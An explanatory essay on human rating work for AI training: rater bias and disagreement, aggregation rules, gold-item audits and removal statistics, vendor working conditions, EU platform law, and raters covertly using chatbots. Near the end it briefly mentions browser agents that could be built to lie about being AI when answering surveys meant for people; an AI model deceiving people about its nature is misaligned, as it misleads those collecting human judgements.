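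People can make the same errors for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that human labellers missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. The crowd's combined answers showed the same pattern. They were usually still better than a single labeller's, but could be worse when targets were extremely rare or common. Ad raters who see mostly relevant ads may therefore miss the same bad ones.

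Vendors also choose raters partly for what they have in common. People who have all lived in the United States for three years will share useful knowledge of American holidays, and probably some of the same blind spots about Canadian ones. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly assumes in its mathematics that people from the same cultural background make correlated errors because they share norms and media. If so, recruiting one rater with a different background may help more than recruiting five similar ones.

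### When disagreement is information

All these methods assume that each item has a true label. That is reasonable for the date of Thanksgiving, but much less so for whether a joke is offensive. If raters differ because they speak differently or hold different values, taking the majority label keeps the larger group's opinion and discards the others without correcting any mistake.

Raters can legitimately disagree about reclaimed slurs, because members of a group may use a word among themselves that would be an insult from an outsider. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities regard such language, cites evidence that judgements of hate speech differ between demographic groups. It also cites a finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both have had training. A vendor could attribute that last result to a lack of skill or to a difference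 in outlook, and couldn't tell which from the labels alone.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led to their choice. They disagreed on 48.7 percent of the posts in the training portion. In the test portion, 42.6 percent of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the crowdworkers agreed that these posts were bad but differed on how bad.

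In 58 percent of pairs of raters who chose different labels, both raters highlighted at least half of the words that either one highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. If these differences in labels came from careless reading, the raters should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters mostly saw the same thing and drew the line between offence and hatred in different places.

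This is good evidence against careless reading, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A rater who finds the line between hate and offence unclear might highlight the slur and then choose a label almost at random. The researchers acknowledge that three ratings per post can't separate real differences from noise. Having the same people rate the posts again a month later could help. If they mostly repeated their labels, their standards would be stable, but if they often switched, much of the disagreement would be noise.

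A vendor could also show raters the relevant fact or rule and see who changes their mind. The rater in Texas would presumably fail the turkey ad after looking up the date of Canadian Thanksgiving. A Venezuelan rater would still understand *torta* to mean cake, whatever they learned about Mexico.

### How preferences vary within and between countries

When disagreement over everyday chatbot answers reflects real differences, the main ones are not between countries, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The study, done at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast or stage fright, and chose the best of four answers to each.

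For most prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a worldwide survey of values. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing self-expression. Each set contained one answer near each end of a dimension, a balanced answer, and a model's default answer.

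People's preferences varied widely within every country. Most people had an average score near the middle, but a substantial number fell into each combination of the two dimensions. The distributions looked much the same in all five countries, so the dimensions did not explain differences between countries. Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries on the same dimensions, but they asked about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that country matters less for wedding toasts.

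Some of the variation within countries must be due to chance. Each participant saw about 14 prompts about these dimensions, perhaps seven for each, and the main analysis left out every case where the person picked the default answer. Someone who chose at random among the other three answers would often end up some way from the middle, and a country of such people would produce a single peak near "balanced", like the one the survey found. Asking people the same questions twice would show how much of the spread is real.

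The researchers also released a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same set of answers, so other researchers can see how much opinions differ on a single prompt. Raters explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons, which should help to separate real preferences from guesses. The quality checks included attention tests.

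Google's raters have to leave their personal opinions aside, but the Community Alignment raters were told to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what "the company or others might value". In a project like Community Alignment, two raters who disagree may both have followed the instructions perfectly, so low agreement is not a sign of bad work.

The dataset still isn't a fair sample of the five countries. All the raters needed some English to read the instructions, and those over 55 often needed live help with the software. In India, 69 percent of the raters were men. The researchers chose a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

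Country matters more when the question is about harm. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets in which people rated the safety or offensiveness of text or images. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones using Inglehart and Welzel's map of values. Cultural zone helped to predict the ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after they allowed for differences between individual raters and items, and for the raters' age, gender and ethnicity where known.

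On average, cultural zone explained only about 5 percent of the variation between individual raters, about as much as the demographic details had. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, likewise reports that people's moral values influence judgements of offence more than geography or culture does. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic details don't consistently explain the differences. A vendor that recruits one person from each country therefore covers very little of the range of opinion.

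An effect that is small on average can still be large for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items met this test. One was a post that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and slow to learn. All five raters from traditional countries with high self-expression found it offensive, but none of the eight raters from secular countries with high self-expression did.

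That figure depends heavily on the threshold. An item counted if the estimated probability of such a split was above 0.5, and raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the share to about 3 percent. Chance alone can produce some of these cases. If two large groups agree about an item, with half of each finding it unsafe, random variation in who rates it would push about 30 percent of such items over the lower threshold and 10 percent over the higher one. Most items don't divide raters so evenly, so the true share of sensitive items is probably well above zero, but an estimate of 10 percent may be too high.

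### Making a decision from divided ratings

Clients need a decision even when raters disagree, because an ad must either run or not and a chatbot must give some answer. Majority voting produces a decision at low cost, is easy to explain, and gives every rater equal power. Much disagreement also comes from tired or careless raters, so a client that kept all of it would preserve their mistakes along with differences in values.

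But a client can make one decision and still keep the individual ratings. If a vendor delivers only the majority label, a vote of 3 to 2 looks the same as a vote of 5 to 0, and the client can't reconsider later. With the full ratings, it can choose a rule to suit the product. The post about the Catholic Church would pass a majority vote by eight raters to five, but it would fail under a rule that removes anything a majority of one cultural group finds offensive. That rule protects religious readers but also lets them block other people's criticism of their church. More ratings can't show which rule is fairer, so the client has to decide and should be able to explain its choice.

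There are several ways to use the whole spread of ratings. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some people want a religious reply and others a secular one. Suppose four out of ten raters prefer a secular reply, three a religious one and three a balanced one, and the other seven all rank the balanced reply second.

- The secular reply wins if the client counts only first choices.
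- The balanced reply wins if the client compares the replies two at a time, since it beats the secular one by six to four and the religious one by seven to three. Choosing between such rules is the subject of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences.
- A distributional approach trains the chatbot to vary its replies in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.
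- A personalised chatbot gives each user the kind of reply that they seem to want.

Personalising condolences requires the company to know something about the user's religion, and it does not help with a public post that thousands of people will read. A chatbot that varied its replies at random would match the overall split in raters' preferences but still give many grieving people the wrong reply.

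For classification tasks, a client can train a model on the proportion of raters who chose each label, so that a vote of two to one becomes 0.67 and 0.33. The client can also train the model to predict each rater's label separately. Muhumuza and colleagues tried both methods on the hate speech data. Neither made the model more accurate on disputed posts, but predicting raters separately made it less confident in its mistakes. They did not test jury learning, in which the client decides how much weight to give each group of raters. The posts came with no information about who the raters were.

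Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity, but note that every extra detail collected makes a rater easier to identify. Raters who have already submitted a passport photograph may not want to disclose their religion too.

None of these methods can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 AI models, and on average only 15 percent of the sets included at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values. The share rose to 60 percent when they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Without that request, a rater who wanted a religious reply would often have had to choose among four secular ones, and the dataset would have recorded a preference for a secular answer.

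## Quality audits during the contract

Passing the exam shows that Ana can rate chatbot answers well when she is trying to get the job. The vendor has to check her paid work to find out whether she still rates them well in her third month.

TELUS International AI gives prospective ad raters some detail about the exam and the identity check, but says only that their work in the following months is "subject to our standard quality assurance checks". It doesn't tell them what the checks are, what score they need or what happens if they fall short. The contract may go into more detail.

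### What each check can detect

A vendor can use gold items, repeated tasks, comparison with other raters, review by a senior rater, and the time each task takes.

Gold items are tasks whose answers the vendor or client fixed beforehand. The vendor mixes them unmarked into ordinary work and counts how many each rater gets right. Because the answers don't come from the other raters, gold items can expose mistakes that all the raters make. But someone has to write the items and settle their answers, and that person may be tempted to pick clear cases, so a rater with a good score may still handle hard cases badly. Raters who learn to recognise gold items can also be careful with those and careless with the rest.

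Repeated tasks need no answer key. The vendor shows Ana the same chatbot answer a few weeks later and compares her two ratings. If she is guessing, or has become stricter without noticing, the ratings will differ. The check misses mistakes she makes every time, and if she remembers the answer, she can repeat her old rating.

Comparing raters with each other takes almost no extra work when several people already rate each item. The vendor calculates how closely each person's ratings follow everyone else's, using statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha or a correlation.

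A senior rater can read Ana's reasons as well as her scores, and so can tell a sound judgement from a lucky guess. This review is the most expensive check, and its reliability depends on the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer who sees Ana's rating before forming an opinion may also be inclined to accept it.

The crudest measure is how long a rater spends on each task. Someone who rates a 2,000-word answer in fifteen seconds can't have read it. A long time is harder to interpret, because the rater may have been checking a fact or taking a break.

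Here is how the automatic checks might work on four invented ad raters for English (CA), where most ads are relevant:

| Rater | Gold items | Repeated tasks | Comparison with others | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Caught | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| Calls every ad relevant without reading it | Caught, if enough gold ads are irrelevant | Missed | Often missed | Probably caught |
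| Misses the wrong Thanksgiving date, as colleagues do | Caught, if a gold item covers it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Looks up the date and notices the mistake | Passes | Passes | Wrongly flagged | May look slow |

The last rater is the best of the four, but a vendor that relied on agreement and speed would rank her below the rater who missed the date. A vendor therefore needs some gold items or expert review, even if they cover only a small part of the work.

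A sudden change in a rater's scores or speed can also suggest that someone else has taken over the account, which the identity check at entry can't detect.

### Two documented protocols

Researchers sometimes publish their audit rules in full. Raters for Community Alignment, Meta's preference dataset, followed their own opinions and could legitimately disagree, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether raters were paying attention rather than whether they agreed with each other.

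In an attention test, only one of the four answers is relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a high school science project, while the other three answers are a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Raters began with ten training tasks, and 9.4 percent of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. Anyone who failed two was removed. Zhang and colleagues also divided the raters into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language, and a queue could start the real work only after its members had passed at least 85 percent of their attention tests.

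These thresholds are fairly lenient. Someone who clicks at random passes a quarter of the tests and has a 56 percent chance of failing both if given two. If everyone did exactly ten tasks, the average rater would have seen only about one test, and many could not have failed two. The queue rule could have missed the rest too, since a queue in which 100 people clicked at random and the other 400 passed every test would just reach 85 percent.

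The researchers also asked for written explanations, which are harder to fake than a click. During training, raters had to justify every choice. Auditors at Meta and managers at the vendor graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85 percent had to be of medium or high quality before a queue could move on. An auditor can recognize a thoughtful reason even while preferring another answer. However, everyone had to write in English so that the managers could audit all the countries. A rater in Italy with good reasons but weak English might have received a low grade.

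In the main phase, raters explained 28 percent of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI. It removed more than 350 people in total, or about one for every ten of the 3,603 in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe rushing as a common problem in crowdsourced work, but these raters had less financial reason to rush than people paid by the task because they earned $28 to $90 an hour.

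Liu and colleagues compared summaries by people and AI models. They could expect more agreement among raters, because anyone can check a summary against its source. They showed raters 5 percent of the samples twice to measure consistency. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha after every 20 samples and reminded raters how to apply the scales whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded from the analysis anyone whose correlation with the other raters dropped below 0.60.

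Three people rated each of the 1,820 samples, so the 167 raters did about 33 samples each on average and would have seen only one or two repeats. Each sample had six summaries with four scores apiece, so a single repeat still gave the researchers 24 pairs of scores to compare. That is enough to spot someone who is guessing, but probably not someone who is slowly getting stricter.

This audit compared raters with each other, whereas the qualification exam had compared them with an expert. The 167 raters covered EU laws in 24 languages and four other datasets, so an even spread would put only about six people in each group. In a group that small, two raters who shared a misunderstanding could make an accurate third rater look unreliable.

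### What happens if two failures mean removal

Suppose a vendor gives every rater 20 gold items a month and removes anyone who fails at least two. A careful rater fails 3 percent of such items and a careless one fails 15 percent. If a rater fails each item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of staying is the chance of failing none or one:

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

The careless rater passes with probability 0.039 + 0.137 = 0.176, so the rule removes them 82 percent of the time. The careful rater passes with probability 0.544 + 0.336 = 0.880, so the rule wrongly removes them 12 percent of the time.

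That looks like a good trade until one considers how many raters of each kind there are. After a decent exam, most should be careful. If 90 out of 100 are, the rule removes about 11 careful raters and 8 careless ones, so more than half of the people it removes were doing good work. Other rules do better:

| Rule for removal | Careless raters removed | Careful raters removed | Removed from a group of 10 careless and 90 careful raters |
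|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 20 items | 82% | 12% | 8 careless, 11 careful |
| 3 failures in 20 items | 60% | 2% | 6 careless, 2 careful |
| 4 failures in 40 items | 87% | 3% | 9 careless, 3 careful |
| 2 failures in 20 items, then 2 in another 20 | 68% | 1% | 7 careless, 1 careful |

The last rule is attractive because only raters who fail the first set of items need a second. It also catches more careless raters and loses fewer careful ones than removal after three failures.

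Applying the original rule every month makes it much harsher. The careful rater is more likely than not to lose the job within six months, even if their work never gets worse. An accuracy target can have the same effect. If a vendor requires 97 percent on 20 gold items, a single mistake means failing, and a rater whose true accuracy is exactly 97 percent will fail 46 percent of the time.

The rule also depends on the answer key being correct. If one of the 20 gold items has the wrong answer, a careful rater will usually fail it, and one more failure will then get them removed. This raises the chance of wrongly removing them from 12 to 43 percent. If many of a vendor's best raters fail the same item, the vendor should check the item before removing anyone.

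Gold items are also slow to catch a careless rater. If they make up 5 percent of tasks, a rater has to finish 400 tasks to reach 20 of them, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes a task. By then the careless rater has given about 57 wrong ratings on ordinary tasks, assuming they fail those at the same rate. Removing the rater doesn't correct the ratings the client already has, so somebody also has to find and redo them.

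### A survey of 160 data workers

The best account of how raters experience these checks comes from two organisations with a stake in the matter. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and represents some of the contractors who work on Google's products. It was also recruiting, and its president called on data workers to join its fight in the union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025).

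The organisers first tried the questionnaire on union members. Between April and July 2025 they posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer than people who were happy with the job or had left it long ago. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Some respondents moderated or wrote content instead of rating it, and only about a fifth were independent contractors. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to US raters in general, and a worse one to freelancers abroad. The report includes no replies from the vendors.

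The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. That hourly rate is plausible for ordinary rating work, since TELUS Digital advertises $14. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when there were no tasks. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective pay to $11.76 an hour.

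Many respondents also felt badly prepared. 15 percent called their training highly effective, 49 percent moderately effective and 36 percent not effective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report in their summary that 87 percent regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37 percent said at least once a month. Even 46 percent is bad, because a vendor's audits would mainly measure its own training if nearly half of its raters often didn't know how to do their tasks.

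One TELUS rater said that the company scores raters every week on quality control tasks, but that its training covers only simple cases. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that she and her colleagues had to reach 97 percent accuracy using shared documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that 75 percent of unusable work was due to poor instructions. A gold item written under outdated instructions would give a bad score to raters who correctly followed the new ones.

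### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing the Guardian, reports that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, contracted thousands of US raters to work on Google's AI for $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said she was under pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined somebody sitting in a car after the diagnosis and googling that text.

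Some of these raters work for GlobalLogic and others for at least seven staffing firms under it, such as Digitive and Cynet. A Digitive worker told the survey's organisers that the man in charge of all rating projects for Google had warned people at a meeting to get their times down because the contract was not yet secure. Another called the time target "the almighty driver". She said raters often couldn't tell whether a target was reasonable until halfway through a task, and never knew how their speed compared with their colleagues'.

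Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised AI answers if they lacked "critical expertise". It then told them to rate the parts they understood instead. In a statement that Android Authority reprinted, Google spokesperson Shira McNamara said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings are useful in aggregate but "do not directly impact our algorithms".

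A rater with no medical training can still judge the style of an answer about chemotherapy, such as whether it is rambling or rude. But this works only if the form has a separate question for each quality or lets the rater leave accuracy blank. If the rater has to give one overall score, a well-written answer with the wrong dose may get a high one, and nobody at Google will know that the rater didn't check the dose.

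Google gave the Guardian a similar reply, saying that quality raters give external feedback that helps it measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its models. This doesn't answer the complaint about speed. If Google uses the ratings to measure its systems, rushing makes the measurements less accurate, and Google could launch a change that it should have rejected.

The raters' complaints about pay led to a separate dispute. In February 2025, a task lead named Levario said that GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions (Fortune, 2025). He said managers also deleted posts about working conditions from internal channels and held a meeting to discourage more. These are allegations in a complaint. If they are true, GlobalLogic also made it harder for raters to compare notes on working conditions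 such as bad instructions and impossible time targets.

Later that year, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning, according to Goreja (2025), summarising a WIRED report. Many of the workers linked the layoffs to their complaints. One said he was "just cut off" and had asked for a reason. A layoff may have nothing to do with the quality of a rater's work, but a rater who gets no explanation can't tell whether they failed an audit, annoyed a manager or worked on a project that ended.

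### How time targets affect quality

Clients have sensible reasons to set time targets. They pay for hours of work, and without a limit some raters would stretch every task. A vendor that pays by the task also needs to estimate how long the task takes, or it can't set a fair price.

In the survey, 69 percent of respondents had a time target, usually called an average estimated time. More than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. For this reason, more than 60 percent skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

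Raters have less reason to work carefully when a vendor treats the average time for a task as a limit. A TELUS rater described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video, which could be three hours long, broke the rules. He said that if he took ten minutes, he was paid for five. At $14 an hour, that cuts his pay to $7 an hour. He loses money whenever he takes extra time to check carefully, but faces consequences for missing a violation only if an audit catches it.

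Paying raters for the average time per task encourages them to choose easy tasks, even when the average is accurate. Suppose half the tasks take three minutes and half take seven, and the vendor pays for five minutes per task at $14 an hour. A rater who does every task earns $14 an hour, one who skips the long tasks earns about $23, and one who gets only long tasks earns $10. If the vendor then recalculates the average from the tasks that raters finished, the paid time per task falls and the long tasks pay even less. The client gets many ratings for easy cases but few good ones for difficult cases, where it probably needs them most.

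Some projects on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, had a stricter time limit. A former worker said that if he went over the maximum time on a one-hour task, the task expired and he earned nothing. On other tasks, he had two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving and got no pay if it didn't. That gives people a strong reason to submit a weak example just before time runs out. The client may then get a distorted picture of the model, because the weak example hides two hours of failed attempts, which are evidence that the model is hard to break.

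Faster, less accurate ratings can still be worthwhile if the client buys more of them. Suppose a rater is right 95 percent of the time when taking ten minutes per rating, and 92 percent of the time when taking five. Three five-minute ratings take 15 minutes, and if their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. The client may well think that improvement is worth the extra five minutes. But if accuracy at five minutes is only 85 percent, the majority of three ratings is right 94 percent of the time, so the client pays for 50 percent more time and gets a slightly worse answer.

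Which of these is closer to the truth must depend on the task. The survey can't settle it, because it measured only whether people said they had enough time, not how many errors they made. Nearly half of those with a time target didn't say it was often too short, so some targets may be reasonable. A vendor could measure how a target affects accuracy by giving randomly chosen raters the same gold items with and without it. Until it has done that, it would be safer to pay for the minutes a long task really takes and use timing only to find people who are impossibly fast.

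### From a failed check to removal

Suppose Ana fails three of 20 gold items because she missed a rule about chatbots that claim to have human feelings. The cheapest remedy is feedback: the vendor shows her the rule, and she rates the next such answer correctly. If she keeps failing, the vendor can retrain and retest her, then limit her to simpler tasks or pause her account, and finally remove her. Zhang and colleagues say they mostly relied on extra guidance, and Liu and colleagues sent reminders before they excluded anyone.

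According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, vendors often use automated systems that flag workers who miss a target and may suspend them until a retest. In the survey, 31 percent of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. For a freelancer, losing access to tasks for even a few weeks has much the same effect as dismissal.

Only 14 percent of them found the vendor's requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50 percent found them somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. A worker on several platforms asked how anyone could improve without knowing why their work had been rejected. Ana can't tell from an unexplained score of 85 percent whether she has misunderstood human-like replies, flattery or something else, so she may change something she was doing right without fixing the mistake.

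Vendors have a reason for secrecy. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said the platform reveals little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. If raters learn which tasks are gold items, they can share the answers, which makes the items useless. But a vendor can explain a failure without revealing much. It could tell Ana which rule she broke, or show her the failed items and stop using them. Replacing three gold items would surely cost less than recruiting and training another rater.

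Secrecy also encourages people to rate in whatever way they think will score well. A rater who suspects that the vendor compares her with others may try to guess what they will choose, which raises agreement but leaves the client knowing less about what she thinks.

Appeals are a check on the audit because they reveal wrong answer keys and bad reviews. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer who lacked it had marked down his work. He had to appeal, and managers often told people in this position to raise their average by producing more good work instead. That advice may be rational for a busy manager, but it leaves the wrong judgement in the data and lets the reviewer repeat it.

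Another Outlier worker was notified that their account was suspended for violating community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automatic reply. The worker then wrote to a favourite manager, mainly to say goodbye, and three months later the manager got the account reopened. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason. The worker may be wrong about the cause, but an appeals process that depends on knowing a friendly manager will miss most of the vendor's mistakes.

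### Automated removal under EU law

Ana lives in Seville, so she may have a legal right to better treatment. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. It covers companies that organise paid work for clients through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be online or in person, so rating chatbot answers at home qualifies. A vendor whose software times tasks and flags accounts very probably meets the definition. A vendor that relied entirely on people for monitoring and decisions might not.

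Under an EU directive, platforms must explain significant decisions, such as suspending or closing an account, and may not leave them entirely to an automated system (Lexgo, *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*). Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Article 11 gives the worker the right to a written statement of the reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the right to ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply.

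A vendor could therefore still use gold items and let software count the failures, but after Ana's second failure a person would have to review her case before the vendor removed her. This could make a difference under the two-failure rule, where most of the people flagged may be careful raters. A reviewer who saw that Ana had failed three items about the same rule might send her the rule instead of closing her account. But a reviewer with a hundred cases to clear in a morning would probably approve whatever the software suggested.

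Ana's enforceable rights depend on the Spanish law that puts the Directive into effect. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) lists a review of the EU rules for December 2029. The Directive doesn't protect a rater in Missouri who fails the same gold items for the same vendor, though the vendor could choose to treat all its raters alike.

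## AI in place of human raters, with and without permission

Suppose Ana passes her audits by pasting each task into a second chatbot and submitting its rating as her own. The chatbot does well on gold items, so her score is excellent. Her ratings are accurate but not authentic, because they are not the judgement of the person paid to give them.

For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts, then used a classifier to estimate which summaries came from an AI model. Summaries labelled as AI-written kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, against 31 percent for the rest, but were much more alike. A client who only wanted good summaries would prefer them, but they would be useless for studying how people summarise, which was the original purpose of the task.

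Similarity between raters also makes pooled ratings less reliable. The majority vote of three raters is more accurate than a single rater only if they make different mistakes. If two of the three copy from the same chatbot, their matching votes always decide the result, so the majority is only as accurate as the chatbot.

Raters can give inauthentic ratings without AI, as did the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers. Using AI also doesn't always make a rating inauthentic. If a rater in Italy explains her choice in Italian and has a program translate it into English, the judgement is still hers.

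Clients also openly use AI to replace or assist raters. The client then knows that the label came from a model, can test the model, and doesn't count it as a person's opinion, even if the label is identical to the one Ana copied.

### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

In September 2026 Cox reported for 404 Media that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox's sources were four anonymous contractors, three of whom worked on OpenAI's projects, and an unspecified number of internal documents. One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

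This is good evidence that such dismissals happen, but it doesn't show how common they are. The closest thing to a count is one contractor's remark that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.

Some contractors review the work of others, and part of their job is to catch AI use. Under one internal document, they may not use GPTZero or any other detection software, because it is unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", looking for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers also post examples on Slack and ask each other whether the work is AI-generated. According to one contractor, the answer is usually yes.

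Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It didn't name the tools. They could be text detectors of the kind that reviewers must avoid, or software that records what people copy and paste.

Reviewers must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, in case the contractor learns to hide it. The reasoning is sound, but an innocent person who writes stiffly can't answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it. A vendor could instead ask a suspected contractor to do a few tasks on a video call and explain each choice.

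### Measurements of covert AI use

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks is now mostly of historical interest. In June 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for 46 summaries of medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries written by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 33 percent of the new summaries as AI-written with a strict threshold and 46 percent with a lenient one. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these two figures together range from 20 to 61 percent.

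A month later, the Prolific study estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. In a follow-up with 720 people, the estimate was 28 percent when nothing discouraged AI use. It fell to 16 percent when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

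In a newer study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI.

The researchers suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 percent) of using AI. They suspected no one in another Prolific group of 50, whom they had asked not to use it. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, because 41 percent of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, and a few people may have run many accounts.

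A vendor can't tell from either figure how many of its own raters use AI. The people studied were writing short answers for about $15 an hour, and they hadn't taken the exams or signed the contracts that raters do. AI use also leaves less evidence in ratings than in writing. If Ana asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on that one, she leaves no pasted text or odd punctuation.

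Browser agents, which can read and click through a page on their own, make this even easier. Xu and Malkin saw none in their data, which predate the general release of such agents. When they tested some themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. A vendor could catch some agents by asking whether they are AI, but not those built to lie about it.

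Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). The rate was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed AI-written answers. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style. Of the 44, 39 percent had rejected work and 39 percent had blocked workers.

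### False accusations

The rate of false accusations is hard to measure because it requires knowing who used AI. Xu and Malkin tried to create a test where this was known by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use AI or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the results to apply to them.

Two studies give a rough idea of how often these checks flag honest workers. In the 2023 Prolific study, the classifier labelled 9 percent of the summaries by workers who had copied no text as AI-written. A few of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's text, so the share of honest workers it flagged was probably lower. Xu and Malkin had two people judge the answers by eye, much as OpenAI's reviewers do. The judges suspected 35 of the 46 participants who had admitted using AI or been flagged by the logs. They also suspected 6 of the other 153, or 4 percent. Those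 six may have been innocent or may have used AI in a way the logs missed.

Even a rate of 4 percent can produce many false accusations if most people are honest. Suppose the logs were right about everyone, and reviewers of 1,000 raters did as well as these two judges:

| Raters who use AI | Correctly accused | Wrongly accused | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 38 | 72% |
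| 8%, as on Prolific | 61 | 36 | 37% |
| 84%, as on Mechanical Turk | 639 | 6 | 1% |

The better a vendor's raters behave, the less it should trust a reviewer's suspicion on its own.

Speed, one of the signs OpenAI's reviewers look for, may not help much either. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes to finish the survey, and the others took six. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster. A simple reading question worked better than one might expect, given that any current chatbot would have passed it. Only 67 percent of the flagged participants got it right, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Perhaps the flagged participants used AI for the writing and clicked through everything else.

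### How Bing turned a model into a rater

Microsoft's Bing search engine has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which other companies have since adapted.

Bing's process starts with gold labels from employees, contractors and members of the public, who marked the results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad while they were searching. They knew what they meant by a search such as "mercury", which an ordinary rater has to guess. Bing had about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result, from around fifty countries.

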